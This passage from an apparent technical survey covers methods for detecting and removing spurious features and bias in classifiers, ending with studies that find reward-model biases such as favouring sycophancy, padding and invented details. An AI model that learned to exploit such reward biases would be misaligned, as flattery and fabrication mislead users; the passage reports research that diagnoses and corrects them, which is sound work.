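### The assumption of independence

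In all these experiments, the target and the sensitive factor are independent, so red objects are no more likely to be square than blue ones. A predictor can still be unfair. Suppose $y$ and $s$ are separate coin flips, and an image contains a mark only if both are heads. Then $y$ is certain to be heads if the mark is there, and has a one in three chance of being heads if it isn't. The best predictor therefore gives heads an average probability of two thirds when $s$ is heads and one third when $s$ is tails, although $y$ is heads half the time in both cases. Locatello and colleagues use this kind of example to prove that optimal prediction doesn't guarantee demographic parity. They note that disentanglement may not help in such cases, because the image doesn't contain enough information to recover both factors.

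When the target is equally common in every group, a perfect predictor satisfies demographic parity, so disentangled representations might be fairer only because they make prediction easier. To check this, the researchers compared each representation with the five closest to it in accuracy. The correlation between disentanglement and fairness weakened but mostly remained. On SmallNORB, a dataset of toy photographs, it disappeared for several measures, including DCI Disentanglement.

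Another experiment tested choosing a predictor by its accuracy on the target, which requires no labels for the sensitive factor. The most accurate predictor was fairer than a randomly chosen one 84.2% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

These results don't carry over easily to spurious correlations, where the target and the bias attribute are dependent by definition. Suppose a representation of Waterbirds had one number for the bird and another for the background. If the number for the bird were at all noisy, a model trained in the ordinary way would still use the background, because the background usually matches the bird. Disentanglement would make it easy to delete the number for the background, but someone would still have to decide to do so.

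### Learning from pairs of images

*Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) trains models on pairs of images that share some factors, such as two nearby frames from a video of a robot arm, without labels for which factors changed. It proves that such pairs are enough to identify a disentangled representation if the number of changed factors is known and some technical assumptions hold.

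In practice, the method also estimates how many changes there are between the two images in a pair. It measures how much each coordinate of the representation differs between the images and sets a threshold halfway between the smallest and largest differences. If the differences are 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 3.0, the threshold is 1.55. The method treats the first three coordinates as unchanged and replaces each one's two values with their average, so only the fourth can describe what changed.

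The experiments compared 6,000 models trained on pairs of images with 9,000 unsupervised ones, on five datasets that included photographs of a real robot. The models trained on pairs were more disentangled, and they also led to fairer predictions when the images in each pair differed in at most one factor. The reconstruction loss during training predicted unfairness about as well as the disentanglement measures did. This is useful because the loss can be computed without any labels, and those measures require labels for every factor.

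But the researchers made the pairs themselves by changing known factors. The proof holds only if the pattern of changes is varied enough to single out each factor. Video of people would probably not meet that condition for protected attributes. A person's pose and the lighting change from frame to frame, but their race and sex don't, so nothing in the pairs would separate race from sex.

### Sampling rare faces more often

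The debiasing autoencoder uses learned factors to change which examples a model trains on. *Uncovering and Mitigating Algorithmic Bias through Learned Latent Structure* (Amini, Soleimany and colleagues, 2019) applies it to face detection, the task of deciding whether an image contains a face. If most training faces have light skin and look straight at the camera, the detector may miss other faces.

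Like other autoencoders, this one compresses each image into a few numbers, here called latent variables, and then reconstructs the image from them. The compressing half also predicts whether the image contains a face. The method trains both tasks together and repeatedly does the following:

1. Compute the latent variables of every training face.
2. For each latent variable, make a histogram of how common its values are.
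3. Sample faces with rare values more often in the next round of training.

The probability of choosing face $x$ is

$$W(x) \propto \prod_i \frac{1}{\hat{Q}_i(z_i(x)) + \alpha}$$

where $\hat{Q}_i(z_i(x))$ is the share of faces whose value for latent variable $i$ is close to that of $x$, and $\alpha$ controls the strength of the correction. Suppose one variable separates 90% of the faces from the other 10%. With $\alpha = 0.1$, each common face has a weight of 1 and each rare face a weight of 5, so rare faces make up 36% of the sample. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, their share rises to 50%. With a very large $\alpha$, it stays at 10%.

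Multiplying the histograms treats the latent variables as independent. If the same 10% of faces are rare on two variables, each of these faces gets a weight of 25, although they are no rarer than if they were rare on only one. They would then make up 74% of the sample.

Amini and colleagues trained the detector on 400,000 images, half of them celebrity faces from CelebA and half without people. They tested it on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from African and European countries, labelled by sex and by lighter or darker skin. The resampling did not use these labels. Their detector performed better overall than an ordinary one and had less bias, which they define as the variance in accuracy between categories.

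The method samples rare faces more often. These faces varied in skin colour, but also in lighting and in whether something covered part of the face, and rarity doesn't show which of these differences matter socially. The method also gives no extra weight to a group that is common in the data but harder to detect. Unlike reweighting by error, it gives mislabelled images extra weight only if they look unusual.

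### Letting a person remove features

A person can judge whether a feature is relevant only if they can tell what it represents. Individual neurons in a language model are hard to interpret because each one often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder addresses this by rewriting the model's internal activity $x$ as a sum of many features, only a few of which are active at once:

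$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \epsilon(x)$$

Here $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is how active it is, $b$ is a constant and $\epsilon(x)$ is the part the features do not capture. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the total activity of the features. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained such autoencoders for Pythia-70M, a small language model, with 64 times as many features as the activity has dimensions. Crowd workers found the features significantly easier to interpret than neurons.

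The researchers used the features in a procedure called SHIFT, which has four steps:

1. Find the features that most affect a classifier's accuracy, by estimating how much its loss would rise if each feature were set to zero.
2. Have a person inspect each one and decide whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the original data.

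The test of SHIFT used a classifier that had to tell professors from nurses based on short biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so there were no bias-conflicting examples for error-based reweighting to upweight. The test data had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

The researchers found 67 features in step 1. For each, they looked at the texts that activated it most and the words it made the language model more or less likely to predict. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant, including some that made words associated with women more likely. In the table, gender accuracy is how often the classifier's output matches the person's gender, so 50% is ideal.

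| Method | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Removing 55 features chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Removing 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
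| Training on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT did better than the concept bottleneck, a classifier that uses only how strongly each text relates to a set of named concepts. With retraining, SHIFT came within three points of a classifier trained on balanced data. It also did at least as well as removing the 55 features that contributed most to gender accuracy, so the human judgements about which features to remove were informative. The researchers couldn't run SHIFT on neurons because they could interpret almost none of them.

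Marks and colleagues say that SHIFT doesn't require knowing the unwanted signal in advance. Their experiment is weak evidence for that, because they built the training data and already knew the signal was gender. It also covers only two professions and one small model. The autoencoders left 1–15% of the variation in the model's activity unexplained, and nobody can inspect that part.

SHIFT avoids the impossibility theorems because a person supplies knowledge that isn't in the data. But people can disagree about a feature. One reviewer might see a feature that responds to words such as "caring" as a gender stereotype, and another as legitimate evidence that someone is a nurse. The reported results don't show how often two reviewers would make the same choice.

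### Blocking features during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning, a technique from 2025, removes unwanted directions from a model's internal activity while the model learns its task, so that it won't come to rely on them. SHIFT, by contrast, removes features after the classifier has learned to use them.

*Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) reports a related experiment with a medical language model and a sparse autoencoder. During fine-tuning, blocking features related to data artifacts improved performance, while blocking the same number of features related to mortality made it worse. The benefit therefore depended on which features were blocked and did not come only from simplifying the model.

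### Letting errors choose the features

Inspecting features by hand takes time. Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *NeuronTune*, replace the reviewer with a statistic. For each class $y$ and each dimension $i$ of the network's last hidden layer, their method compares two medians:

$$\delta_i^y = \text{median activation on misclassified examples} - \text{median activation on correct examples}$$

For each class, a dimension's score is its median activation on the images the model misclassifies minus its median activation on those it classifies correctly. A positive score means the dimension is more active when the model gets that class wrong. For example, a dimension that responds to land might have a median activation of 0.9 on misclassified waterbirds, which are mostly on land, and 0.2 on correctly classified ones. Its score is 0.7, so the method sets it to zero for every image. The method does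 this to every dimension with a positive score for at least one class, then retrains the last layer on equal amounts of data from each class. It repeats this process and chooses the final model by the total size of the scores, so it doesn't use group labels for tuning.

The table shows how worst-group accuracy depends on the data used to find the dimensions, and on whether the method removes them.

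| Data used to find dimensions | Dimensions removed | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Yes | 78.0% | 58.5% | 42.0% | 80.0% |
| Validation data | No | 82.7% | 53.9% | 63.4% | 81.5% |
| Validation data | Yes | 92.2% | 83.1% | 72.1% | 82.4% |
| Half the validation data, with the other half used for retraining | Yes | 92.5% | 87.3% | 72.5% | 82.7% |

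Removing the dimensions raised accuracy by 29 points on CelebA but by less than one point on CivilComments, where nearly all the improvement came from balancing the classes. The method needs data that the model wasn't trained on, probably because a network that has memorised its training set makes too few informative errors on it. The balanced validation set of Waterbirds can't fully explain why validation data helps, because it also helped greatly on CelebA, where the validation set isn't balanced.

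Partially removing the unwanted dimensions didn't work. On CelebA, multiplying them by 0.2 gave a worst-group accuracy of 71.5%, compared with 73.0% for leaving them unchanged and 87.3% for setting them to zero. If a dimension is only scaled down, retraining can compensate by giving it a larger weight.

Zheng and colleagues prove that the method brings a simplified linear model closer to an unbiased one. In the proof, the model comes to rely more on the true signal while its reliance on the spurious feature stays the same, so the theory doesn't show that the method removes the bias completely. In real models, dimensions also mix several properties. Among images of people without blond hair, the dimensions with the highest scores were most active on women. For waterbirds, the dimensions with the lowest scores responded to both the birds and water.

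The statistic identifies features associated with the model's errors, but those features aren't always spurious. In the two-feature example from the theory section, the method would remove $X_2$ even if $X_2$ were the true signal.

### Letting a second model choose

*Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) presents D2CP, a method that uses a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. An encoder turns each image into several "concept tokens", and the diffusion model has to reconstruct the image using them. This encourages each token to capture a separate visual property.

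The method then trains a simple classifier to predict the task label from the tokens. It keeps the images in each class that this classifier is most confident about, averages their tokens, and scores concept $k$ for class $c$ as

$$r_{c,k} = \left|\langle \bar{E}_{c,k},\, \Delta W_k \rangle\right|$$

where $\bar{E}_{c,k}$ is the average token and $\Delta W_k$ is the difference between the classifier's weights for the two classes. A high score means that the concept strongly influences the classifier. The method treats the concepts that score highly for both classes as spurious, and uses them to give each training image an inferred bias label.

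In the second stage, two small sets of added inputs, called prompts, adapt a large pretrained image network that stays fixed. One set produces features for predicting the task label, and the other produces features for predicting the inferred bias label. From each set of features, the method removes the directions that the other set's classifier uses, a step called cross-projection. It trains both parts with group DRO on the inferred groups. It also uses a second set of inferred labels from XRM, an earlier method that derives them from the behaviour of a biased model.

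The experiments used Waterbirds, CelebA, coloured digits, and MetaShift, in which most cats are indoors and most dogs are outdoors. The table shows worst-group accuracy for different combinations of the parts.

| Concept labels | XRM labels | Cross-projection | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | Coloured digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 75.0% | 67.4% | 71.7% | 9.4% |
| Yes | No | No | 85.6% | 84.4% | 75.9% | 87.2% |
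| No | Yes | No | 86.3% | 84.6% | 74.9% | 91.0% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 86.9% | 88.9% | 81.6% | 91.3% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 83.3% | 88.7% | 71.8% | 88.4% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 90.8% | 91.8% | 82.2% | 92.0% |

Concept labels worked about as well as the simpler XRM labels, and the two together worked better than either alone. Cross-projection was less reliable, and without XRM labels it lowered accuracy by 2.3 points on Waterbirds and 4.1 on MetaShift. Inaccurate concept labels may partly explain this, since replacing them with the true background labels raised the result on Waterbirds from 83.3% to 90.4%.

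Zhao and colleagues used group labels to choose the version of each model with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation data, although they describe D2CP as fully unsupervised. Their CelebA results are hard to compare with NeuronTune's because they used a different type of network. That network's worst-group accuracy was already 67.4% before any correction, compared with about 40–50% for ordinary training in most of the earlier experiments.

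If the groups are numbered in the usual way, the concept labels were correct for 98.7% of blond women in the CelebA training data but only 50.3% of blond men. About 70% of the blond people labelled as men would then be men, compared with 14% in GEORGE's best cluster. When the researchers changed the selected concept and generated new faces, the apparent sex changed but most other details stayed the same.

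This is good evidence that the method found sex on CelebA, but the score doesn't explain why it found sex rather than hair colour. A classifier trained to recognise blond hair should also depend strongly on hair colour, so a concept that captured hair colour could score just as highly. The method would then treat the feature the classifier is supposed to use as the bias. A person looking at the generated faces could notice this mistake, but D2CP doesn't include such a check.

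## Experiments in which a pretrained model names the bias

In some methods, a pretrained model examines a classifier's errors or data and describes the suspected bias in words, for example as "forest" or "the answer is long". A developer can read the description and reject it. The method then turns the description into group labels for a technique that normally needs them, such as group DRO. D2CP, by contrast, does not name the concept it treats as the bias.

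### From misclassified images to keywords

Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, developed a method for images called Bias-to-Text. It collects the images in each class that a classifier gets wrong, has a captioning model describe them, and extracts common keywords. It then checks each keyword with CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image. The score of keyword $a$ is

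$$s(a) = \text{sim}(a, D_{\text{wrong}}) - \text{sim}(a, D_{\text{correct}})$$

where sim is the keyword's average similarity to the images the classifier got wrong or right. If "forest" has an average similarity of 0.25 to the misclassified waterbirds and 0.23 to the others, its score is 0.02. The published scores seem to be 100 times larger, so this would appear as 2.

For waterbirds, "bamboo forest" scored 3.61 and "forest" 2.27, while "bird", which fits every image, scored −0.09. For blond people in CelebA, "man" scored 1.06 and "actress" −1.63. The high-scoring keywords matched the known biases in both datasets. Kim and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.95 between a keyword's score and the classifier's accuracy on images that match it. This is weaker evidence than it looks because both numbers are calculated from the same CLIP similarities and classifier errors.

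Kim and colleagues got group labels by keeping the keywords that scored above 1 and using CLIP to match each image to the closest group. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Group labels in training | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 47.7% | 62.6% |
| GEORGE | No | 54.9% | 76.2% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 81.5% | 83.8% |
| Group DRO with Bias-to-Text groups | No | 90.4% | 90.7% |
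| Group DRO with true groups | Yes | 90.0% | 89.9% |

The inferred groups worked as well as the true ones. They scored less than a point higher, a difference smaller than the variation between runs with the true groups. The table covers only labels used in training, not in tuning.

Keywords can also help when errors come from wrong labels. In ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the keyword "bee" appeared for images labelled "fly", and some of these showed bees. Someone who reads the keyword can correct the labels instead of giving these images extra weight.

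The captioning model can make the same mistakes as the classifier. The highest-scoring keyword for misclassified landbirds was "seagull", at 3.10, although gulls count as waterbirds in this dataset. Like the classifier, the captioning model probably guessed the species from the water in the background. The error was harmless here because "seagull" still led to pictures with water. If both models had the same bias about people, a developer might mistake a wrong caption for a correct one.

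Five captioning models all produced "man", "forest" and "beach", so the strongest keywords don't depend on one model. Kim and colleagues warn that such models may describe medical and satellite images poorly.

### Asking a language model for hypotheses

Common keywords can't express every bias. Suppose that in one class of training images a yellow box is always to the left of a red box. "Yellow", "red" and "box" might all be common in the captions, but the bias is in how the boxes are arranged. *LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to show what a language model can add by reading whole captions. *MAVias* (2024) uses a language model more simply, to sort tags describing image contents into those relevant to the class and those that aren't.

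LADDER works as follows:

1. Translate the classifier's internal features into CLIP's representation, and subtract the average for misclassified images of a class from the average for correctly classified ones.
2. Find the captions or medical reports closest to this difference. They describe what the successes have and the failures lack.
3. Have a language model read these texts and propose attributes the classifier may rely on, along with sentences for testing each one.
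4. Use the sentences to estimate which images have each attribute, and check whether errors are more common without it.
5. For each attribute, retrain the last layer on held-out data that balances the inferred groups. For a new image, use the version whose attribute matches it best.

On chest X-rays, the method showed that a model for detecting collapsed lungs relied on chest tubes, which doctors insert to treat the condition. Its accuracy on patients with a collapsed lung was about 98% if they had a tube and 31% if they didn't, so it is of little use for diagnosing patients who haven't been treated yet.

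The next table shows worst-group accuracy. In the medical datasets, the worst group is patients who have the condition but not the feature the model relies on, such as a chest tube.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | NIH chest X-rays | RSNA mammograms | VinDr mammograms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.1% | 62.2% | 60.3% | 69.8% | 45.6% |
| Group DRO with true groups | 87.1% | 88.1% | 71.1% | 72.3% | 67.1% |
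| Last-layer retraining with true groups | 88.2% | 87.1% | 70.5% | 71.2% | 68.1% |
| LADDER | 91.4% | 88.9% | 76.2% | 76.4% | 82.5% |

LADDER may have beaten the methods with true labels because it corrects for several attributes, while they correct for only one. It also benefits from a balanced validation set on Waterbirds, but not on the medical datasets. The 60.3% for ordinary training on the X-rays is hard to reconcile with the 31% above, since both are supposedly for patients without tubes. They may differ because the 31% relies on inferred labels.

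A drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the classifier uses the attribute. Ghosh and colleagues report 97.3% accuracy on waterbirds that are flying and 68.6% on the others. Flying birds may be easier to recognise, or CLIP may label birds as flying when the image shows open water.

The language model can also use records that come with an image. For one set of mammograms, it used the metadata to find a 19.5-point gap in accuracy between patients aged 70 or over and younger ones. Methods that use only images could easily miss this gap. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP and the language model have their own biases, which may affect the findings. *GH-ESD* (2025), which covers models that locate individual objects in images, also uses a language model to propose explanations and then checks them statistically.

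### Testing whether the classifier uses a pattern

*UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava's method for text, tests more directly whether a classifier relies on a proposed pattern. Their main test used MNLI, the dataset described earlier, where the task is to decide whether the first sentence in a pair implies the second (entailment), contradicts it or does neither (neutral).

The method first shows a language model, GPT-4o, small batches of training examples without their labels. GPT-4o proposes superficial patterns and writes each as a line of code that returns true or false. One rule divides the number of words that the two sentences in an example share by the length of the shorter sentence, and returns true if the result is above 0.5. If a sentence of eight words and one of five share four words, the result is 0.8, so the rule returns true. Because the rules are code, they return the same result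 every time and take almost no compute to run on the whole dataset.

GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns for MNLI. The method removed duplicates and faulty code, then kept only patterns that were linked to a label in two separate parts of the data, which left ten. It measured the link with the odds ratio. For example, 53% of pairs whose second sentence contains a negation word such as "never" are contradictions, compared with about 28% of other pairs, so the odds ratio is $(0.53/0.47)/(0.28/0.72) \approx 2.9$.

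Next comes the causal test. GPT-4o edits examples to remove the pattern while keeping the label correct. For example, "The museum was open all day" contradicts both "The museum was not open" and "The museum was closed", but only the first of these contains a negation word. The code checks that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks that the label still holds. *UNMASK* then compares the classifier's predictions before and after the edit:

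$$\Delta p = p(y_k \mid x_{\text{edited}}) - p(y_k \mid x_{\text{original}})$$

where $y_k$ is the label linked to the pattern. The method counts a pattern as used if this probability falls by more than three percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant. Ravuru and Srivastava tested two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, after training them on MNLI. Some of the patterns were:

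| Pattern | Linked label | Odds ratio | Average fall (BERT) | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences share over half their words | Entailment | 3.2 | 13.2 points | Both |
| Negation word in second sentence | Contradiction | 2.9 | 7.9 points | Both |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long as first | Neutral | 3.3 | 11.1 points | Both |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | Contradiction | 8.1 | 10.1 points | BERT |
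| "Always" or "every" in first sentence, "never" or "no" in second | Contradiction | 10.0 | 7.4 points | Neither |

The test confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Ravuru and Srivastava cite the last row as evidence that a model may not use a pattern even if the pattern has a high odds ratio. But BERT's average fall in that row was almost as large as for negation words, and the test had only 27 examples, so a larger one might well have confirmed the pattern.

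Sentiment in film reviews is a better example, because words such as "superb" predict a positive label by expressing the reviewer's opinion. The test confirmed none of the 13 patterns it examined on two review datasets. A purely statistical method might have removed words like "superb".

### Using the rules as group labels

Each confirmed rule splits the training examples into those where it is true and those where it is false. Combined with MNLI's three labels, this gives six groups per rule. *UNMASK* draws equal numbers from these groups and passes them to methods that normally need group labels.

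For natural language inference, the researchers measured the effect with HANS, a test made of sentence pairs that share many words, such as "The lawyer thanked the doctor" and "The doctor thanked the lawyer", where the first doesn't imply the second. The best method trained a small model on the rules alone, so that the main model would learn what the rules couldn't explain. It raised BERT's accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0% and RoBERTa's from 74.5% to 78.6%. Last-layer retraining did no better than ordinary training.

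On CivilComments, last-layer retraining worked best, raising worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8% for BERT and from 55.7% to 72.1% for RoBERTa. Kirichenko and colleagues had reported 70.1% with hand-labelled groups, though in a separate experiment. The rules included six of the dataset's eight demographic identities, but not "male" or "female".

Ravuru and Srivastava also compared the rules with single words strongly associated with toxicity. With the same statistical checks and retraining, BERT scored 68.2% with the words, lower than with the rules, so the more complex rules helped. But with the method that trains a small model on the rules, a simple word list scored 69.3%, compared with 66.0% for *UNMASK*. The causal test added little, since dropping the one rule that failed its stricter version raised BERT's result by 1.2 points, less than the variation between runs.

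### Finding unlisted biases in reward models

A reward model scores a language model's answers during training, so the language model learns to produce whatever the reward model scores highly. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured biases in five high-quality reward models. They found that problems with length, overconfidence and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) persisted despite earlier attempts to fix them. They also found new biases involving answer order and the styles of particular language models.

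Ravuru and Srivastava ran the first half of their method on RewardBench 2, a test set of good and bad answers for evaluating reward models. In its safety questions, apologetic refusals were strongly linked to the preferred answer, with an odds ratio of 161. In questions that test whether an answer stays on topic, the rejected answers differed in length and formatting. They didn't test any reward model, so the results don't show whether a model would use these patterns. Some of the patterns may not be biases, since refusing a dangerous request is often the right answer.

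Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, searched for biases in an actual reward model, Skywork-V2-8B. A language model reads sampled answers with their scores and suggests attributes that high-scoring answers share. Other models rewrite answers to add or remove each attribute, changing as little else as possible. The strength of the reward model's preference for attribute $A$ is the average difference in reward:

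$$R(A) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(x, y_{A=1}) - R(x, y_{A=0})\right]$$

Here $x$ is the user's question, and $y_{A=1}$ and $y_{A=0}$ are the versions of the answer with and without the attribute. The attribute counts as a bias if $R(A)$ is positive but a separate language model judge prefers the version without it more than half the time. The method then creates variations of the most promising attributes and repeats the test.

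The search produced 17 candidates, and ten passed a final test on new questions. The strangest was a bias toward three spaces between words in answers to political questions. The search found it by luck, because one sampled answer contained a typing error. The language model first suggested spelling mistakes, then repeated words, then extra spaces. The reward model scored answers lower for the first two and higher for the third.

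Another candidate was an unsourced quotation from an official. The researchers broadened this description by hand to cover invented details in answers about events that never happened. The reward model favoured such details, although the judge preferred answers containing them only 16% of the time.

The search probably misses some biases. When Wang and colleagues planted known biases, the language model found them most often if some sampled answers had the attribute and many others didn't. It may therefore overlook an attribute that nearly every answer shares. A bias in the reward model also might not affect a language model trained with it. For example, a reward model may favor triple spaces, but a language model that never writes them is never rewarded for them.

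### Correcting a reward model

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, also use what they find to correct the reward model. They train a language model to explain why the reward model scored one answer above another. To test an explanation, they add the named behaviour to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its score, and remove it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its score. They then train the explaining model to prefer explanations that pass both tests.

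Even after this training, most explanations failed at least one test. For one reward model, 48% of the explanations from the best explaining model passed both tests, compared with 36% of those from GPT-4o without such training. A plausible explanation is therefore weak evidence until someone has tested it.

The researchers used 50 pairs of answers to identify six behaviours that might earn undeserved rewards, including padding, polished language and repeating the user's details. These findings weren't entirely independent of earlier work, because the explaining model's training data included examples of known reward-model biases.

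To correct the reward model, He and colleagues took pairs of answers in which people preferred one, and rewrote the other to add one of these behaviours. They then trained the reward model to keep preferring the original choice. With $y^+$ as the preferred answer, $\tilde{y}^-$ as the rewritten one and $p$ as the user's request, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(R(p, y^+) - R(p, \tilde{y}^-)\big)$$

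Suppose the preferred answer scores 2.0, and padding raises the other answer's score from 1.0 to 2.5. The loss rises from 0.31 to 0.97, so training pushes the reward model to give padding less credit.

The researchers compared this with training on the same amount of ordinary preference data. RewardHackBench and JudgeBiasBench test resistance to superficial features, and JudgeBench tests general ability.

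| Reward model | Training | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | None added | 70.2 | 62.6 | 58.6 |
| FsfairX | Ordinary data | 74.8 | 65.1 | 59.4 |
| FsfairX | Rewritten answers | 77.8 | 70.4 | 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral | None added | 70.2 | 69.0 | 63.5 |
| RM-Mistral | Ordinary data | 76.2 | 70.1 | 61.6 |
| RM-Mistral | Rewritten answers | 78.7 | 74.5 | 62.2 |
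| Skywork | None added | 76.9 | 75.8 | 70.7 |
| Skywork | Ordinary data | 77.6 | 76.4 | 71.5 |
| Skywork | Rewritten answers | 78.0 | 76.6 | 70.3 |

On RewardHackBench, ordinary data alone produced at least 60% of each model's gain. The rewritten answers mattered more on JudgeBiasBench, except for Skywork, which barely improved. *BiasReducer* (2026) describes an approach that needs less compute because it changes only the reward model's final layer, using features from a network similar to a sparse autoencoder.

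### Deciding whether a named pattern is a bias

A pattern that a classifier relies on can be legitimate. In *UNMASK*'s causal test on CivilComments, insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect. Removing them lowered the predicted probability of toxicity by 67 percentage points. A moderator would probably want a classifier to take insults into account, although it shouldn't label every comment that contains one as toxic.

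One of the ten confirmed biases in the reward model Skywork-V2-8B was a preference for suggesting professional support to people distressed by a conspiracy theory. The judge rated this unfavourably, but some readers would consider it helpful. He et al. list precise statements of uncertainty among their six suspicious behaviours, though such statements are useful when the numbers are right and mislead when a model invents them.

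Readable descriptions let people make these distinctions. Kim and colleagues leave the final decision to the user, and Ghosh and colleagues recommend that experts such as clinicians check a proposed bias before anyone corrects it. The accuracy figures don't show how much such checks improve the result.

People can't review a bias that the method can't describe. *UNMASK*'s code can't capture topic, style or subtler differences in meaning. For the RewardBench 2 questions that test whether answers follow precise instructions, none of *UNMASK*'s 95 candidate patterns passed the statistical checks. Ravuru and Srivastava couldn't tell whether the data had no superficial patterns or only ones that their rules couldn't express.

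## How supervised methods perform on inferred labels

Developers usually turn clusters, topics and named patterns into inferred group labels, then pass them to a technique designed for true labels. How well the technique works depends on how many labels are wrong and which examples are mislabeled.

### How wrong labels shrink a measured gap

Let $A$ be an example's true group and $\hat{A}$ its inferred group, each 0 or 1. A share $p$ of inferred group 1 truly belongs to group 1, and so does a share $q$ of inferred group 0. The model gives the positive answer to a share $r_1$ of true group 1 and $r_0$ of true group 0. Suppose its predictions are independent of the inferred label given the true group, so that within each true group it treats correctly and wrongly labelled examples alike. Then

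$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid \hat{A}=1) = p\,r_1 + (1-p)\,r_0$$

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid \hat{A}=0) = q\,r_1 + (1-q)\,r_0$$

and subtracting the second line from the first gives

$$\text{measured gap} = (p-q)(r_1-r_0)$$

For example, a lender approves 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 0, a gap of 20 points. With $p = 0.8$ and $q = 0.3$, it approves 56% of inferred group 1 and 46% of inferred group 0, so the measured gap is 10 points. If $p = q$, the inferred labels are independent of the true groups and the measured gap is always zero.

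Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019) prove an equivalent result in *Noise-tolerant fair classification* and use it to correct fairness constraints. In this example, a developer who wants a true gap of at most 4 points should allow a measured gap of at most 2. The same rule works for equal opportunity if $p$ and $q$ are calculated only from people whose true outcome is positive.

The formula is most reliable when someone adds the label errors on purpose. Lamy and colleagues point out that an organisation can protect privacy by randomly flipping some group labels before it releases a dataset. If the groups are equally large and it flips 25% of the labels, every measured gap is half the true one, and anyone who knows the flipping rate can correct the measurement.

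### How training can close only the measured gap

Under the independence assumption, a measured gap of zero means a true gap of zero (unless $p = q$). But training a model to close the measured gap can break that assumption. Suppose each inferred group has 100 loan applicants, with $p$ and $q$ as before. The table shows how many applicants the lender approves, first with the original model and then with three models that approve 51 people from each inferred group.

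| Model | Inferred 1, truly 1 (80 people) | Inferred 1, truly 0 (20) | Inferred 0, truly 1 (30) | Inferred 0, truly 0 (70) | Measured gap | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48 | 8 | 18 | 28 | 10 points | 20 points |
| Model A | 41 | 10 | 15 | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| Model B | 44 | 7 | 20 | 31 | 0 | 16 points |
| Model C | 48 | 3 | 23 | 28 | 0 | 30 points |

Model A approves about half of each true group. Model B makes approval harder for everyone in inferred group 1 and easier for everyone in inferred group 0, which it could do if the labels were inferred from zip codes and its inputs included zip codes. Among people who truly belong to group 1, Model B approves 55% of those labeled correctly and 67% of those labeled incorrectly, so its predictions depend on the inferred label. Model C widens the gap between the true groups.

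Training on the inferred labels can't distinguish between these three models by their measured gaps, so it will favour whichever predicts the task labels best. The risk is greatest when the inferred labels come from features that the model also uses, as they do with most clusters and attribute classifiers.

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*, prove a limit on how unfair a model can be to the true group when it is fair to the inferred one, without assuming independence. Suppose an inferred group is the right size, but 20% of the true group's members have the wrong label. If the model gives positive answers to the inferred group at exactly the same rate as to the whole population, its rate for the true group can differ from the population's by at most 20 percentage points.

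### Reweighting and resampling

Wrong labels harm reweighting and resampling most when one group is much smaller than the other, because mislabelled members of the large group can outnumber the real members of the small one.

Suppose an algorithm labels the backgrounds in Waterbirds and gets a random 10% wrong. It would label about 156 waterbirds as being on land, but only about 50 of those would actually be on land. If each inferred group then gets half of the waterbirds' total weight, the waterbirds that are actually on land get 16% of it. They would get 50% with correct labels and 5% without reweighting.

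The most direct comparison of label sources comes from Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations*. Their classifier uses CLIP, the model that matches images with text. They leave CLIP itself unchanged and train only a few numbers that stand in for words in the description of each class. Each example in group $g$ gets a weight proportional to

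$$\frac{1}{N_g}\exp\left[\eta\,(1-\bar{p}_g)\right]$$

where $N_g$ is the size of the group, $\bar{p}_g$ is the average probability the classifier gives to the correct task label, and $\eta$ controls how much extra weight difficult groups get. A further step gives each class the same total weight.

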